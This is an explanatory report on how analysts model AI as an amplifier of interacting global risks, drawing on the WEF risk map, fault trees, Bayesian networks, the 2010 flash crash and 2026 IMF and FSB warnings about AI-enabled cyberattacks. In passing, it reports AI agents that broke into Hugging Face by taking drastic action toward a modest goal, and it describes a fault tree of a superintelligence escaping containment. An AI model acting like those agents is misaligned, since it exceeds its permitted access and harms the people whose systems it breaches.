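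Analysts can include AI in such a model either as another risk, with its own causes and effects, or as a factor that changes how strongly two other risks affect each other. The claim that AI makes crises compound often depends on the second role, which several of these models cannot represent.

### A map of what experts expect

The best-known map of interacting risks appears in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. In August and September 2025, the Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations, who scored the likely severity of 33 global risks from 1 to 7. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for the next two years and 5th for the next ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

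To find the links, the Forum showed each respondent ten randomly chosen risks and asked them to name up to five others that each one would be likely to trigger. It left out of the map any link that fewer than a quarter of respondents had named. Inequality came out as the most interconnected risk, followed by economic downturn.

Lawrence and colleagues had complained that the World Economic Forum's maps recorded only which risks people expected to appear together. The 2026 question was about which risks trigger others, so the answers concern causes, but they are still opinions, and the Forum did not measure whether any risk actually causes another. The Forum's press release described inequality as "fuelling other risks". However, the score used to rank the risks counts links in both directions, so a risk that many others cause could rank first without causing much itself.

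AI is one of the 33 risks on the map. A separate map of its own links shows 13 other risks, including misinformation, cyber insecurity, unemployment and disruptions to critical infrastructure. Armed conflict, infectious disease, and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are missing, although the same report's chapter on AI discusses military mistakes and AI-designed bioweapons. This may be because respondents could name only five consequences of AI, so one that everybody ranked sixth would have received no votes. Only 934 people answered this part of the survey, and about 283 of them would have seen any given risk. With so few answers, a link that 27 per cent of people named is hard to distinguish statistically from one that 23 per cent named, but the cut-off allows only the first onto the map.

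The World Economic Forum gave two possible reasons for AI's low rank in the two-year outlook. Respondents may think its harms are distant, or they may count them as part of other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second reason is right, the low rank is not evidence against the claim that AI is a threat multiplier. Someone who thinks AI mainly makes cyberattacks worse could reasonably record that under cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth.

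Such opinions also vary for reasons that may have little to do with the risks. In a separate Forum survey of more than 11,000 business leaders, those in Germany ranked AI as the biggest threat to their country, while those in France did not rank it in their top five, though companies in both countries can buy much the same AI.

Events cannot disprove the map as a record of opinion. Testing it as a claim about causes would require turning its links into predictions and checking them. One such prediction might be that supply chains fail more often in the two years after governments impose sanctions.

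### Loops and grids

In a causal loop diagram, a plus sign on an arrow means that an increase in the first quantity is claimed to raise the second, and a minus sign means that it is claimed to lower the second. Ransom payments let gangs buy better tools, which leads to more successful attacks and more payments, so this loop reinforces itself. Successful attacks also make hospitals spend more on security, which leads to fewer successful attacks, so this second loop limits the first. In general, a loop with zero or an even number of minus signs reinforces a change, and a loop with an odd number counteracts it.

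An analyst can add AI to the diagram with an arrow to the number of successful attacks. Drawing AI as strengthening the effect of gangs' income on attacks is harder, because arrows point to quantities, not other arrows. Evidence could show that an arrow is wrong, for example if gangs that earned more one year were no more successful the next. But the diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger, so it is compatible with attacks rising or falling.

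A model can also consist entirely of AI agents that affect one another. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) developed a notation for diagrams of such agents and used scenarios to identify harms that no single agent would produce. In a scenario about an electricity network, trading agents that behave like a herd make the market unstable. Scenarios like this can reveal a risk that a list of separate hazards would miss, but they do not show how likely it is.

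In a cross-impact matrix, experts give each of several events a probability, then fill in a grid that has the same events as rows and columns. Each cell contains the probability of the column's event if the row's event has happened. Analysts can catch some inconsistent estimates by arithmetic alone. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a major attack on payment systems this year at 20 per cent and the chance of a bank panic at 5 per cent, and thinks that an attack would make a panic 30 per cent likely. The chance of an attack and a panic together is then 6 per cent, which is more than the 5 per cent the expert gave to panics of every kind, so at least one of the three estimates has to change.

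Events can also provide evidence against these estimates. If ten such attacks passed without a panic, the estimate of 30 per cent per attack would look too high, because it implies only about a 3 per cent chance of that outcome.

The drawback is that experts must make so many judgements. A grid of the Forum's 33 risks would have 1,056 cells, not counting each risk's effect on itself, whereas a respondent to the Forum's survey could name at most 50 links. Adding a row for AI would show how AI changes the probability of every other event, but not whether it strengthens the link between payment attacks and panics. To show that, the experts would have to fill in the grid twice, once for a world with AI in wide use and once for a world without it.

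### How a loop multiplies stress

Once the links have numbers, an analyst can calculate what a feedback loop adds. Suppose that two risks each start with a stress of 1, and each passes a share *a* of its stress to the other. In the first round, each receives *a* from the other. It passes on a share *a* of what it has received, so in the second round each receives *a*², and so on. The final stress on each is

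1 + a + a² + a³ + … = 1 / (1 − a)

The table shows the result for three invented values of *a*, and what happens if the true value is slightly different.

| Share passed on (a) | Final stress on each risk | If a is 0.05 lower | If a is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.7 | 20 |

If *a* is 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. In reality the total would reach a maximum, because a hospital cannot lose more beds than it has, and the formula would then stop applying.

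Small errors in *a* matter so much because the final stress depends on the gap between *a* and 1. When *a* is 0.9, the gap is 0.1, so an error of 0.05 can halve the gap and double the final stress. Nobody can measure the link between, say, unrest and recession to within 0.05, so for tightly linked risks the final stress mostly reflects the analyst's guess about *a*.

The same problem affects estimates of AI's contribution. Suppose AI raises *a* by 0.1. If *a* was 0.3 before, the final stress rises from 1.4 to 1.7, but if it was 0.8, the stress doubles from 5 to 10. Two analysts who agree about what AI does could report multipliers of about 1.2 and 2 solely because they disagree about the value of *a* without AI.

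Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Cutting the link from the first risk to the second keeps the second at 1 and limits the first to 1 + *a*. The first risk then ends at 1.9 instead of 10 if *a* is 0.9, and at 1.95 instead of 20 if *a* is 0.95. The reduction is large in both cases, so a government could decide to cut the link without knowing the exact value of *a*.

The formula also makes a testable prediction. If *a* is constant and below 1, each round of effects must be smaller than the last, so the formula would not fit if a second wave of food export bans raised prices more than the first.

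### Risks that switch on and off

The loop formula gives an end point but no timing. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) presents a model in which each global risk is either active or passive at any moment. A passive risk can become active for internal reasons, or because an active neighbour in the network sets it off. Both kinds of activation happen at random, each at its own average rate.

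This kind of model can distinguish the two places for AI. In this invented example, a risk has an internal rate of 0.1 a year, and each active neighbour adds another 0.1. The table gives the chance that the risk becomes active within a year if its neighbours stay as they are.

| | No active neighbours | Three active neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 33% |
| AI doubles the internal rate | 18% | 39% |
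| AI doubles the effect of each neighbour | 10% | 50% |

If AI only strengthens the links between risks, it makes no difference in years without a crisis, so researchers could not see the danger in records from those years. They would have to compare crisis years with and without AI, and there are few of either.

The two cases would also be hard to separate in practice, because researchers may see that a risk has become active without seeing what triggered it. They could not even agree on when some risks, such as inequality, became active, because these have no obvious start date as a bank failure does.

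### Pathways and fault trees

Other models, such as Chin's flowcharts of six catastrophic risks, set out the steps within a single risk that lead to harm. Where applicable, Chin treats an AI model's capability as the starting hazard, because people can use the same capability for medical research or for weapons. Chin also distinguishes linear pathways, such as an attacker using AI to make a weapon, from non-linear ones, in which feedback could turn a minor disruption into the collapse of a supply chain. Chin suggests traditional risk management for linear pathways and methods that examine the whole system for non-linear ones. But Chin modelled each risk separately, which makes it harder to see how one catastrophe might lead to another.

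Analysts can also overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of a long pathway if they misjudge how its steps are related. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out a sequence of six transitions, from a hazardous use of AI, through failed attempts to stop the harm spreading, to a permanent catastrophe. It gives no probabilities and argues that each transition needs its own evidence. If, for illustration, each transition has a probability of one half on its own and they are all independent, the chance that all six happen is one in 64. But if a single weakness, such as a government that cannot respond, decides all six, the chance is one in two. Evidence about each transition in isolation could not distinguish these cases.

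A fault tree shows explicitly how steps combine. The analyst starts with the harm and works down to its causes, joining them with AND gates, where every cause is necessary, and OR gates, where any one is enough. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, identify a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use of the method. They point out that it assumes people can list most of the ways a system might fail. Engineers can do this for a reactor, but an AI system that works in many settings may fail in ways nobody has listed.

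Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied fault trees to AI that is far more intelligent than people. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions at once:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build an AI that can start this process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to make its goals safe.
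- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

This model includes AI only as a standalone hazard, with no branch for an epidemic or a war that AI makes worse. Barrett and Baum did not estimate probabilities because they considered many of the inputs too uncertain. A catastrophe of this type that happened without one of the six conditions they consider necessary would show that the model is wrong, but it can't be safely tested that way.

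They were also unsure about the structure of the tree. Where they did not know whether disaster would require both of two safety failures or only one, they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". If, for illustration, each failure has a 10 per cent probability and the two are independent, the probability of disaster is 1 per cent with an AND gate and 19 per cent with an OR gate. Better estimates of the two failure probabilities would not show which gate is correct.

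### Two systems that share an AI model

Assuming independence is especially risky at an AND gate. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail in 1 per cent of years (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 per cent of 1 per cent of years, or 0.01 per cent.

If both systems run on the same AI model, and faults in it cause a tenth of each system's failures, those faults bring down both systems in 0.1 per cent of years. Each system also fails for separate reasons in about 0.9 per cent of years, and the chance that both do so in the same year is about 0.008 per cent. The total chance that both fail in the same year is therefore about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the figure for independent systems.

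A second backup would not help much if it used the same model. Three independent systems would all fail in the same year once in a million years, but three that share the model would do so about once in a thousand years.

The shared model could also make each system more reliable while making joint failure more likely. Suppose it cuts each system's failures from 1 per cent of years to 0.5 per cent, and a fifth of the remaining failures come from the model itself and so affect both systems. Both then fail together in about 0.1 per cent of years, ten times as often as two independent systems would at the original rate. A hospital that tested each system separately would see the improvement but miss the higher risk of joint failure.

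The problem could go unnoticed even with a large amount of data. If 10,000 hospitals each had such a pair of systems and all failures were independent, about one hospital a year would lose both. If the hospitals all relied on the same AI model, and a fault in it took down both systems at every hospital in one year out of a thousand, about one hospital would still lose both in an ordinary year. Decades of records could look exactly as they would if the failures were independent. Investigators would learn more by finding out which systems depend on the same model, or by switching that model off in a drill, than by waiting for joint failures.

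### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table giving its probability under every combination of its causes. The invented risks of 1, 2, 5 and 8 per cent for AI and international tension would form one such table. The analyst does not have to decide whether effects add or multiply, because the table can hold any four probabilities. AI can therefore be a cause in its own right and also change the effect of another cause.

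An analyst can also reason from effects back to causes. In the example of the two systems, both fail in 0.108 per cent of all years, and the shared model is responsible in 0.1 per cent of all years. An analyst who knows only that both failed should therefore be about 93 per cent confident that the shared model was responsible.

Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use such a network to judge whether AI-enabled cyberattacks have crossed a limit, such as one at which a developer should pause deployment. The network includes defences as well as attackers' capabilities, so a change in either can alter the estimate. This is an advantage over the cybercrime models of Murray and colleagues, which left out improvements in defence.

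The tables grow quickly, however. A variable with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, one with five needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to guess most of these, because few of the combinations have ever occurred.

The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly represent two risks that increase each other. A modeller can work around this by giving each variable a separate copy for every month, so that unrest in January affects the economy in February, which then affects unrest in March. This requires estimates of how quickly each effect occurs.

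Many models avoid these difficulties by treating their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might rise and fall together. For example, an AI system that writes better malicious code probably also writes more convincing fraudulent emails. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper did not settle which type of model suits which AI risk, and Jackson and colleagues warn that results from different types are hard to compare.

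A Bayesian network is nevertheless easier to refute than a map, because leaving out an arrow is also a claim that data can contradict. Suppose a network shows a shared software supplier as the only common cause of failures at two hospitals. Failures at hospitals with different suppliers should then coincide no more often than chance predicts. If they coincide much more often, the network has left out a cause.

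### Simulating two shocks together

A researcher can measure how much two shocks compound by running a simulation four times: with neither shock, with each one alone, and with both. The researcher subtracts the losses in the first run from those in the others, then compares the loss from both shocks together with the sum of the losses from each alone. To measure AI's contribution, the researcher has to repeat all four runs with AI in a different role. The table shows invented results for a region's hospitals.

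| Loss compared with no shock | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic only | $4 million | $4 million |
| Cyberattack only | $3 million | $5 million |
| Both | $9 million | $14 million |
| Excess over the sum | $2 million | $5 million |

AI adds $5 million to the loss when both shocks strike. Of this, $2 million comes from the more damaging cyberattack and would be lost even without an epidemic. The other $3 million arises because AI makes the two shocks compound more. Simulating only the double shock would give the $5 million total but would not separate the two parts.

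The excess is only as reliable as the rules that produce it. If the researcher programs the simulation so that deaths rise steeply once the wards are full, two shocks that fill the wards will produce a large excess. That result follows from the rule and is not independent evidence that real hospitals behave that way.

A useful simulation of AI and compounding shocks would first have to reproduce the losses from real epidemics and cyberattacks that happened separately. It would need data on spare capacity, recovery times and which organisations depend on the same AI models. It would also need evidence of what AI changes, such as the number of attacks or the speed of repairs, and this is hard to get from existing records. Jackson and colleagues note that public lists of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

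Finally, the researcher would need a real double shock that was not used to build the simulation. If a region suffered an epidemic and an AI-assisted attack in the same month and lost about $9 million instead of the predicted $14 million, the researcher would have reason to doubt that the shocks had compounded. A single case would not be conclusive, since either shock might have been unusually mild.

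## Evidence from financial markets and cyberattacks

Finance comes closer than most fields to providing the records such a simulation would need. A market falls sharply somewhere almost every year, whereas decades can pass between severe pandemics. Exchanges log each trade to a fraction of a second, so investigators can reconstruct a crash and see who sold when. Bank supervisors collect reports of what banks own and owe, and run stress tests to estimate how a hypothetical shock would affect them. If AI makes shocks compound, the effect should be easier to detect in finance than in wars or epidemics. Records of cyberattacks are less complete, partly because victims often have reasons not to disclose them.

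### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, amid worries about Greek government debt. They then plunged and recovered most of the loss in well under an hour. Staff at two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the episode from trading records and published their account later that year.

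In their account, a large investment firm used a computer program to sell a very large number of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of share prices. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms avoid holding large positions for long, so they soon began to sell as well, often to one another. Their trades pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster.

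To see how this loop works, suppose the program sells a tenth of the previous minute's volume. If 1,000 contracts change hands in a minute, it sells 100 in the next. If fast traders also pass each of those 1,000 contracts among themselves four more times in that first minute, the volume is 5,000 and the program sells 500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

Other buyers withdrew as the price fell, and the fall spread from futures to shares because traders keep the two prices close together. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for a few seconds, and the futures price began to recover when trading resumed. Some shares kept falling, and a few briefly traded at a penny.

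The economist Andrei Kirilenko and his co-authors later concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, while trading in much the same way as on other days. Their strategy did little visible harm on ordinary days but became harmful once the large order arrived, so a regulator who had examined it only on ordinary days would have missed the danger. The programs followed fairly simple rules and were nothing like modern AI, so the crash is evidence about fast automated trading in general.

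The same investment firm had previously sold a similar number of contracts without crashing the market, but it did so over several hours, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of the price. This suggests that the way the firm sold mattered, although market conditions were also different.

The causes remained in dispute despite all these records. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. The regulators' report had not identified him. Investigators took five years to name a possible contributor to an event this well documented, so they are unlikely to settle quickly what AI contributed to a war or an epidemic.

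### Traders that think alike

In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) raised two concerns about AI in markets. AI moves trading and lending decisions closer to real time, which leaves people less opportunity to intervene. It may also synchronise trading strategies, making the prices of different assets move together more than they used to.

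A small amount of synchronisation can matter a lot. Suppose 100 firms each buy or sell $1 million of shares, and each is equally likely to do either. If they decide independently, their trades mostly cancel out, and the typical gap between buying and selling (its standard deviation) is $10 million. If they all follow the same model, the gap is always $100 million. In general, for *n* firms whose decisions have a correlation of ρ with one another, the typical gap in millions of dollars is

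√(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 100 firms and a correlation of 0.1, the gap is about $33 million, more than three times what it would be if the firms were independent. The effect is hard to spot from inside any one firm, because each firm still buys half the time and sells half the time.

Firms can end up on the same side of the market by copying each other, which economists call herding, or by reasoning alike. An experiment on AI traders should test both. Researchers can test for copying by giving each trader a different private hint about what a share is worth, letting the traders see one another's trades, and recording how often they ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. They can test for reasoning alike by giving all the traders the same news and hiding everyone's trades. AI traders might copy each other less than people do but reason more alike, since copies of one model don't need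 to watch each other to reach the same conclusion. A finding that AI herds less than people would ease concerns about some kinds of bubble, but it would not rule out a sudden wave of selling by firms that rent the same model.

Estimating ρ from laboratory results would also require figures on how many firms use each model. Adrian called for better information on where financial firms use AI and what they depend on. Without that information, supervisors cannot estimate ρ until a crisis occurs.

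### A failure that needed no attacker

A fault at a shared supplier can disrupt many firms at once, even if their trading has nothing in common. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and some banks had trouble serving customers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

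This was a common-cause failure that involved no attacker. It shows that organisations in unrelated industries can depend on the same software without planning for its loss. It is also part of the baseline for judging claims about AI, since such failures already happen. An attacker who used AI to find a flaw in equally widespread software would be exploiting a dependence that AI did not create.

The outage did not set off a financial crisis. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any large failure of shared software will lead to a panic, because customers' records survived, the cause was public within hours, and nobody was trying to make things worse. A deliberate attack that corrupted account balances during a market slump would test the idea under worse conditions.

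Defence against AI-assisted attacks could make such accidents more likely. If attackers exploit flaws sooner, companies have to install updates sooner, with less time to check them. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of the danger to organisations that fail to keep up with faster patching. In 2024, however, receiving an update promptly harmed CrowdStrike's customers, and those whose computers were switched off when it went out escaped the damage.

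### Official warnings about cyberattacks in 2026

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) argued that cyber risk was increasingly about correlated failures. Banks share software, cloud services and payment networks. Advanced AI cuts the time and cost of finding flaws in them, so attackers are more likely to find and use flaws in several widely used systems at once. Anthropic had recently given a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when non-experts used it. The IMF expected that an attack on several institutions at once might undermine confidence, stop payments and force firms short of cash to sell assets at low prices.

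That claim is about amplification, because the attackers and the shared software both exist without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) similarly wrote that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws and widening the range of systems in which people find them. They did not regard new types of attack as the main concern.

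The IMF also listed reasons why the danger was smaller than it might be. The most capable models were not yet widely available, and specialised financial software, whose code is private, is harder to target than open-source software. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly.

In August a second warning came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI (the most advanced models) may be able to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the whole market. He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as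 Martin reported.

Martin's article described the cyber risk from frontier AI as the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system, a phrase taken from the letter. Bailey's full sentence, quoted in Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, does begin with "For the financial system". But in the FSB (2026) press release, the phrase comes straight after a description of frontier AI, and a separate paragraph covers government debt, private lending and high share prices. Bailey may therefore have meant only that cyber risk is the most urgent problem AI poses for finance, not that it is more urgent than all other financial dangers.

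Neither warning estimated how much AI raises the risk. The most relevant figure comes from *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an October summary of the IMF's latest stability report. In more than 70 per cent of reported cases so far in 2026, software companies had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it, compared with less than half that share in 2021. *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, in The Business Times, reported that the share had risen by 20 percentage points in the past year.

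The share was therefore about 50 per cent in 2025 and no more than about 35 per cent in 2021. It rose faster in the last year than in the four before, as one would expect if AI had begun to help attackers, but a share can also rise without any increase in fast attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit 200 flaws in one year and 140 the next, and that in each year they exploit 100 of them almost immediately. The share of fast attacks rises from 50 to 71 per cent only because there were fewer slow ones, perhaps because companies got better at fixing old flaws. Analysts would need the number of attacks, and some record of which attackers used AI, to tell the two explanations apart.

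Other evidence from the summer is just as ambiguous. Martin noted that Microsoft and other companies were issuing more fixes, but nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. More fixes could mean software has become more dangerous, or that defenders are using AI to find flaws before attackers do. The lack of widespread exploitation may also mean attackers had not caught up by the start of September.

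The IMF also sees a large role for AI in defence. Banks use it to detect intruders and fraud, and developers can use it to remove flaws before they release a program, which protects every customer at once. According to Bentzien (2026), in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*, the October report called frontier models powerful tools for attack and decisive ones for defence. In May the IMF thought attackers had the advantage, because they can find and use a flaw faster than companies can fix it. That advantage could shrink if companies installed fixes faster, even without any change in the AI.

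AI's role in an individual attack is also hard to establish. Suppose that attackers shut down a water company's pumps. Investigators could show that AI was involved if they found the attackers' conversations with a chatbot, or if an AI company traced the activity to one of its accounts. As in the hospital case, they still would not know what the attackers could have done without AI. They could not infer AI's involvement or the difference it made from the timing of the attack, even if it came in a year when AI had become much better at hacking. AI's part in the break-in at Hugging Face was easier to trace, because METR could read what the agents had written to one another.

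### AI as the first shock

The October report also contains a different claim about AI. Vamvakidis and Wu named three growing risks: a fall in share prices driven by AI, a sharper rise in the interest rates that governments pay, and cyberattacks. The first risk concerns AI as an industry, in which investors have put a great deal of money. If its profits disappoint, the price of anything connected with it could fall. According to the report, as quoted in NDTV's *IMF Flags AI Risks, Cyber Threats To Global Financial Stability*, weaker AI investment "could be a shock that triggers a market correction".

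In this scenario AI starts the trouble and debt amplifies it, whereas in cyberattacks the attackers start it and AI amplifies it. A headline that the IMF has warned about AI and financial stability could refer to either risk, and evidence for one does not support the other. The two risks also depend on partly opposite developments, since AI has to be very capable to transform cyberattacks, while investors would lose most if it turned out to be less useful than they had hoped.

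Cheaper AI could cause a market slump and a wave of cyberattacks at the same time. The IMF cited growing evidence that companies can deliver AI's capabilities with less investment than markets expect. If powerful models became cheap, expensive data centres would lose value, and more criminals could afford good tools.

The IMF wrote that its three risks "do not necessarily threaten financial stability" by themselves but could become systemic if existing vulnerabilities amplified them, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* had applied the same framework to the war in the Middle East, and gave borrowing and close links between institutions as examples of vulnerabilities.

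Borrowing amplifies a fall in prices. For example, an investor with $100 of her own money might borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares, so her holdings are twice her own money. If the shares fall by 2 per cent, she loses $4, leaving her with $96 of her own money and $196 of shares. To return to a ratio of two, she must sell $4 of shares, or 2 per cent of her original holdings, which brings them down to $192. If she had started with $300 of shares, a ratio of three, she would have had to sell 4 per cent. In general, a fall of *x* per cent forces an investor with a ratio of *L* to sell about (L − 1) × x per cent of her holdings.

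Those sales push the price down further. If each 1 per cent that such investors sell lowers the price by *k* per cent, the second fall is k × (L − 1) × x, and it forces more sales. This is the feedback loop described earlier, with k × (L − 1) as the share of the stress passed on, so the total fall is about

x / (1 − k × (L − 1))

The value of *k* tends to be higher when investors have borrowed to buy the same few shares. The table gives the total fall after an initial fall of 2 per cent.

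| Holdings as a multiple of own money (L) | Borrowers hold varied shares (k = 0.2) | Borrowers hold the same few shares (k = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.0% |

Concentration alone adds 0.4 percentage points to the fall and extra borrowing alone adds 0.8. If the two did not interact on the additive scale, the total fall would be 3.7 per cent, but it is 5.0 per cent. Bailey made the same kind of claim in his letter, writing that the issue was not simply more borrowing but that "leverage is interacting with high valuations and market concentration" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). Few claims about AI and compounding risk name the interacting factors so clearly.

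Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report on the October study, gives data on the factors. Hedge funds' share positions and borrowing against shares together grew from 10 to about 15 per cent of the advanced economies' annual output after 2024. The largest operators of data centres issued 10 per cent of the world's investment-grade corporate and other bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had borrowed heavily to bet on a few AI companies, made losses and had to sell assets to provide more collateral. The IMF used this case as an example of the danger. The case shows that the first turn of the loop can happen, but not how large *k* is for the whole market.

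AI companies have also invested in one another. Vamvakidis and Wu counted 14 deals since 2023 that combined about $300 billion of investment in shares with $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a company that received such an investment got into difficulty, the investor's stake would fall in value and the orders the company had promised might never come. Lenders to either company would then be less likely to get their money back.

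The IMF's view of the danger has changed. In October 2025 its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that companies had funded the boom mainly with shareholders' money instead of loans, so a fall in AI shares need not spread to the rest of the financial system. Realtid contrasted his remark with the new report, but the two are compatible because borrowing has grown. Together they imply that falls in AI shares should spread further when borrowing is high. Researchers could test this without waiting for a crash by comparing the many small falls of the past few years.

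### What stress tests can show

A supervisor who runs a stress test first chooses a scenario, such as a recession with falling share prices, and then estimates what each bank would lose on its loans and investments. The supervisor subtracts the losses from the bank's capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money, and checks whether enough remains to meet a minimum. The test shows which banks would be weak if the scenario happened, but does not estimate how likely the scenario is.

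In the IMF's 2026 test, banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets fell below the required level, compared with 18 per cent a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu nevertheless described banks as resilient overall. The two tests used different scenarios, so some of the four-point rise may come from that change rather than from weaker banks or from AI making the system more fragile. The 2025 test assumed a recession with high inflation and rising government bond yields, according to Dnews' *Η σιωπηλή ανάδυση των nonbanks και η επιρροή τους στις διεθνείς αγορές*, a Greek report. The 2026 test assumed a downturn caused by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets, according to MyJoyOnline. The IMF could measure the effect of the change by running the 2025 scenario on the banks of 2026.

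The IMF's 2025 test came close to measuring how shocks compound. When the IMF added shocks to non-bank financial firms, such as investment funds and insurers, to its main scenario, the share of weak banks rose from 18 to 21 per cent, according to *ΔΝΤ*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. That three-percentage-point rise is evidence of compounding only if the added shocks would have raised the share by less on their own.

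The IMF could measure how far the AI slump and the bond shock compound in the 2026 scenario by using the four runs described earlier for the hospital simulation. In April, Bailey warned that the risk of several vulnerabilities giving way at once had increased, according to Mondo Visione. The runs could show how much damage such a combination would do, but not whether it had become more likely.

Like the hospital simulation, a stress test is only as reliable as its rules. If the designers leave out a link between banks and investment funds, banks will appear able to withstand a shock to those funds. If they assume that every bank keeps its assets during a slump, they will miss the forced selling that makes slumps worse. Supervisors can use real slumps to correct such mistakes. After a fall in AI shares, they can enter the actual price changes into the model and check whether it identifies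 the banks that got into trouble.

Cyberattacks need a different kind of test. A bank with plenty of capital still can't make payments if its computers are down, so the useful measure is how long it would take to restore them. The IMF called in May for cyber stress tests, and Bailey asked firms to make sure they could rebuild critical systems from empty machines. Martin described a scenario from Britain's *National Risk Register* in which an attack overwrites data central to the financial system and recovery takes years. If shocks arrived once every two years on average, the invented rate used earlier, there would be a 78 per cent chance of another shock interrupting a three-year recovery. Banks could measure their recovery time, rather than assume it, by rebuilding their systems in a drill.

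## The argument that interacting AI harms could cause a global catastrophe

A bank that needs weeks to rebuild its computer systems is in serious trouble, but the country around it will survive. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considered whether many such harms could together destroy humanity's long-term potential, which is what Ord means by an existential catastrophe. His argument has three premises:

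- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will cause an existential catastrophe, or amount to one.

### Assumptions and a limited aim

Bales assumed that over the coming decades AI will improve quickly and spread through the economy, the armed forces and research. He assumed that it will speed up change, but that people with AI tools will still be able to follow it. He also assumed that many governments and companies will share power, with none able to defy all the others. Finally, he assumed that AI agents will become common, but that none will pursue a goal without limit or use wildly unexpected means to reach a harmless one.

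Together, these assumptions rule out the best-known scenario, in which a machine far smarter than people takes over within days, so the argument is relevant to people who find that scenario far-fetched. But the assumption about agents seemed more plausible in February 2025, when Bales finished the paper, than it has since the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents there apparently took drastic action to achieve a modest goal, although nothing suggests that their goals were unlimited.

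Bales compared his approach to how NASA considers the ways a space mission could fail. Engineers look for failures plausible enough to guard against, but don't have to show that any of them will happen. Similarly, Bales claimed only that each premise is plausible enough to be worth exploring.

The word "plausible" leaves a wide range of possible probabilities. If it means a one-in-three chance for each premise, given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 4 per cent chance of being true. If it means one in ten, the chance is one in a thousand. Bales gave no figures, and anyone who doubts his assumptions would put both chances lower.

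### Seven kinds of harm

Bales discussed seven harms. Four involve misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. The others are accidents, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He called the last two systemic because they emerge from many people's actions rather than one event.

He cited the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The attack was carried out without today's AI, so it shows how much harm a cyberattack can do, but not how much AI would add. Accidents also happen without AI, so AI adds to the risk only if it does worse than whatever it replaces. Bales suggested that this could happen if a company accepted more errors because AI is cheaper than staff, or if AI failed less often but brought down a whole network when it did.

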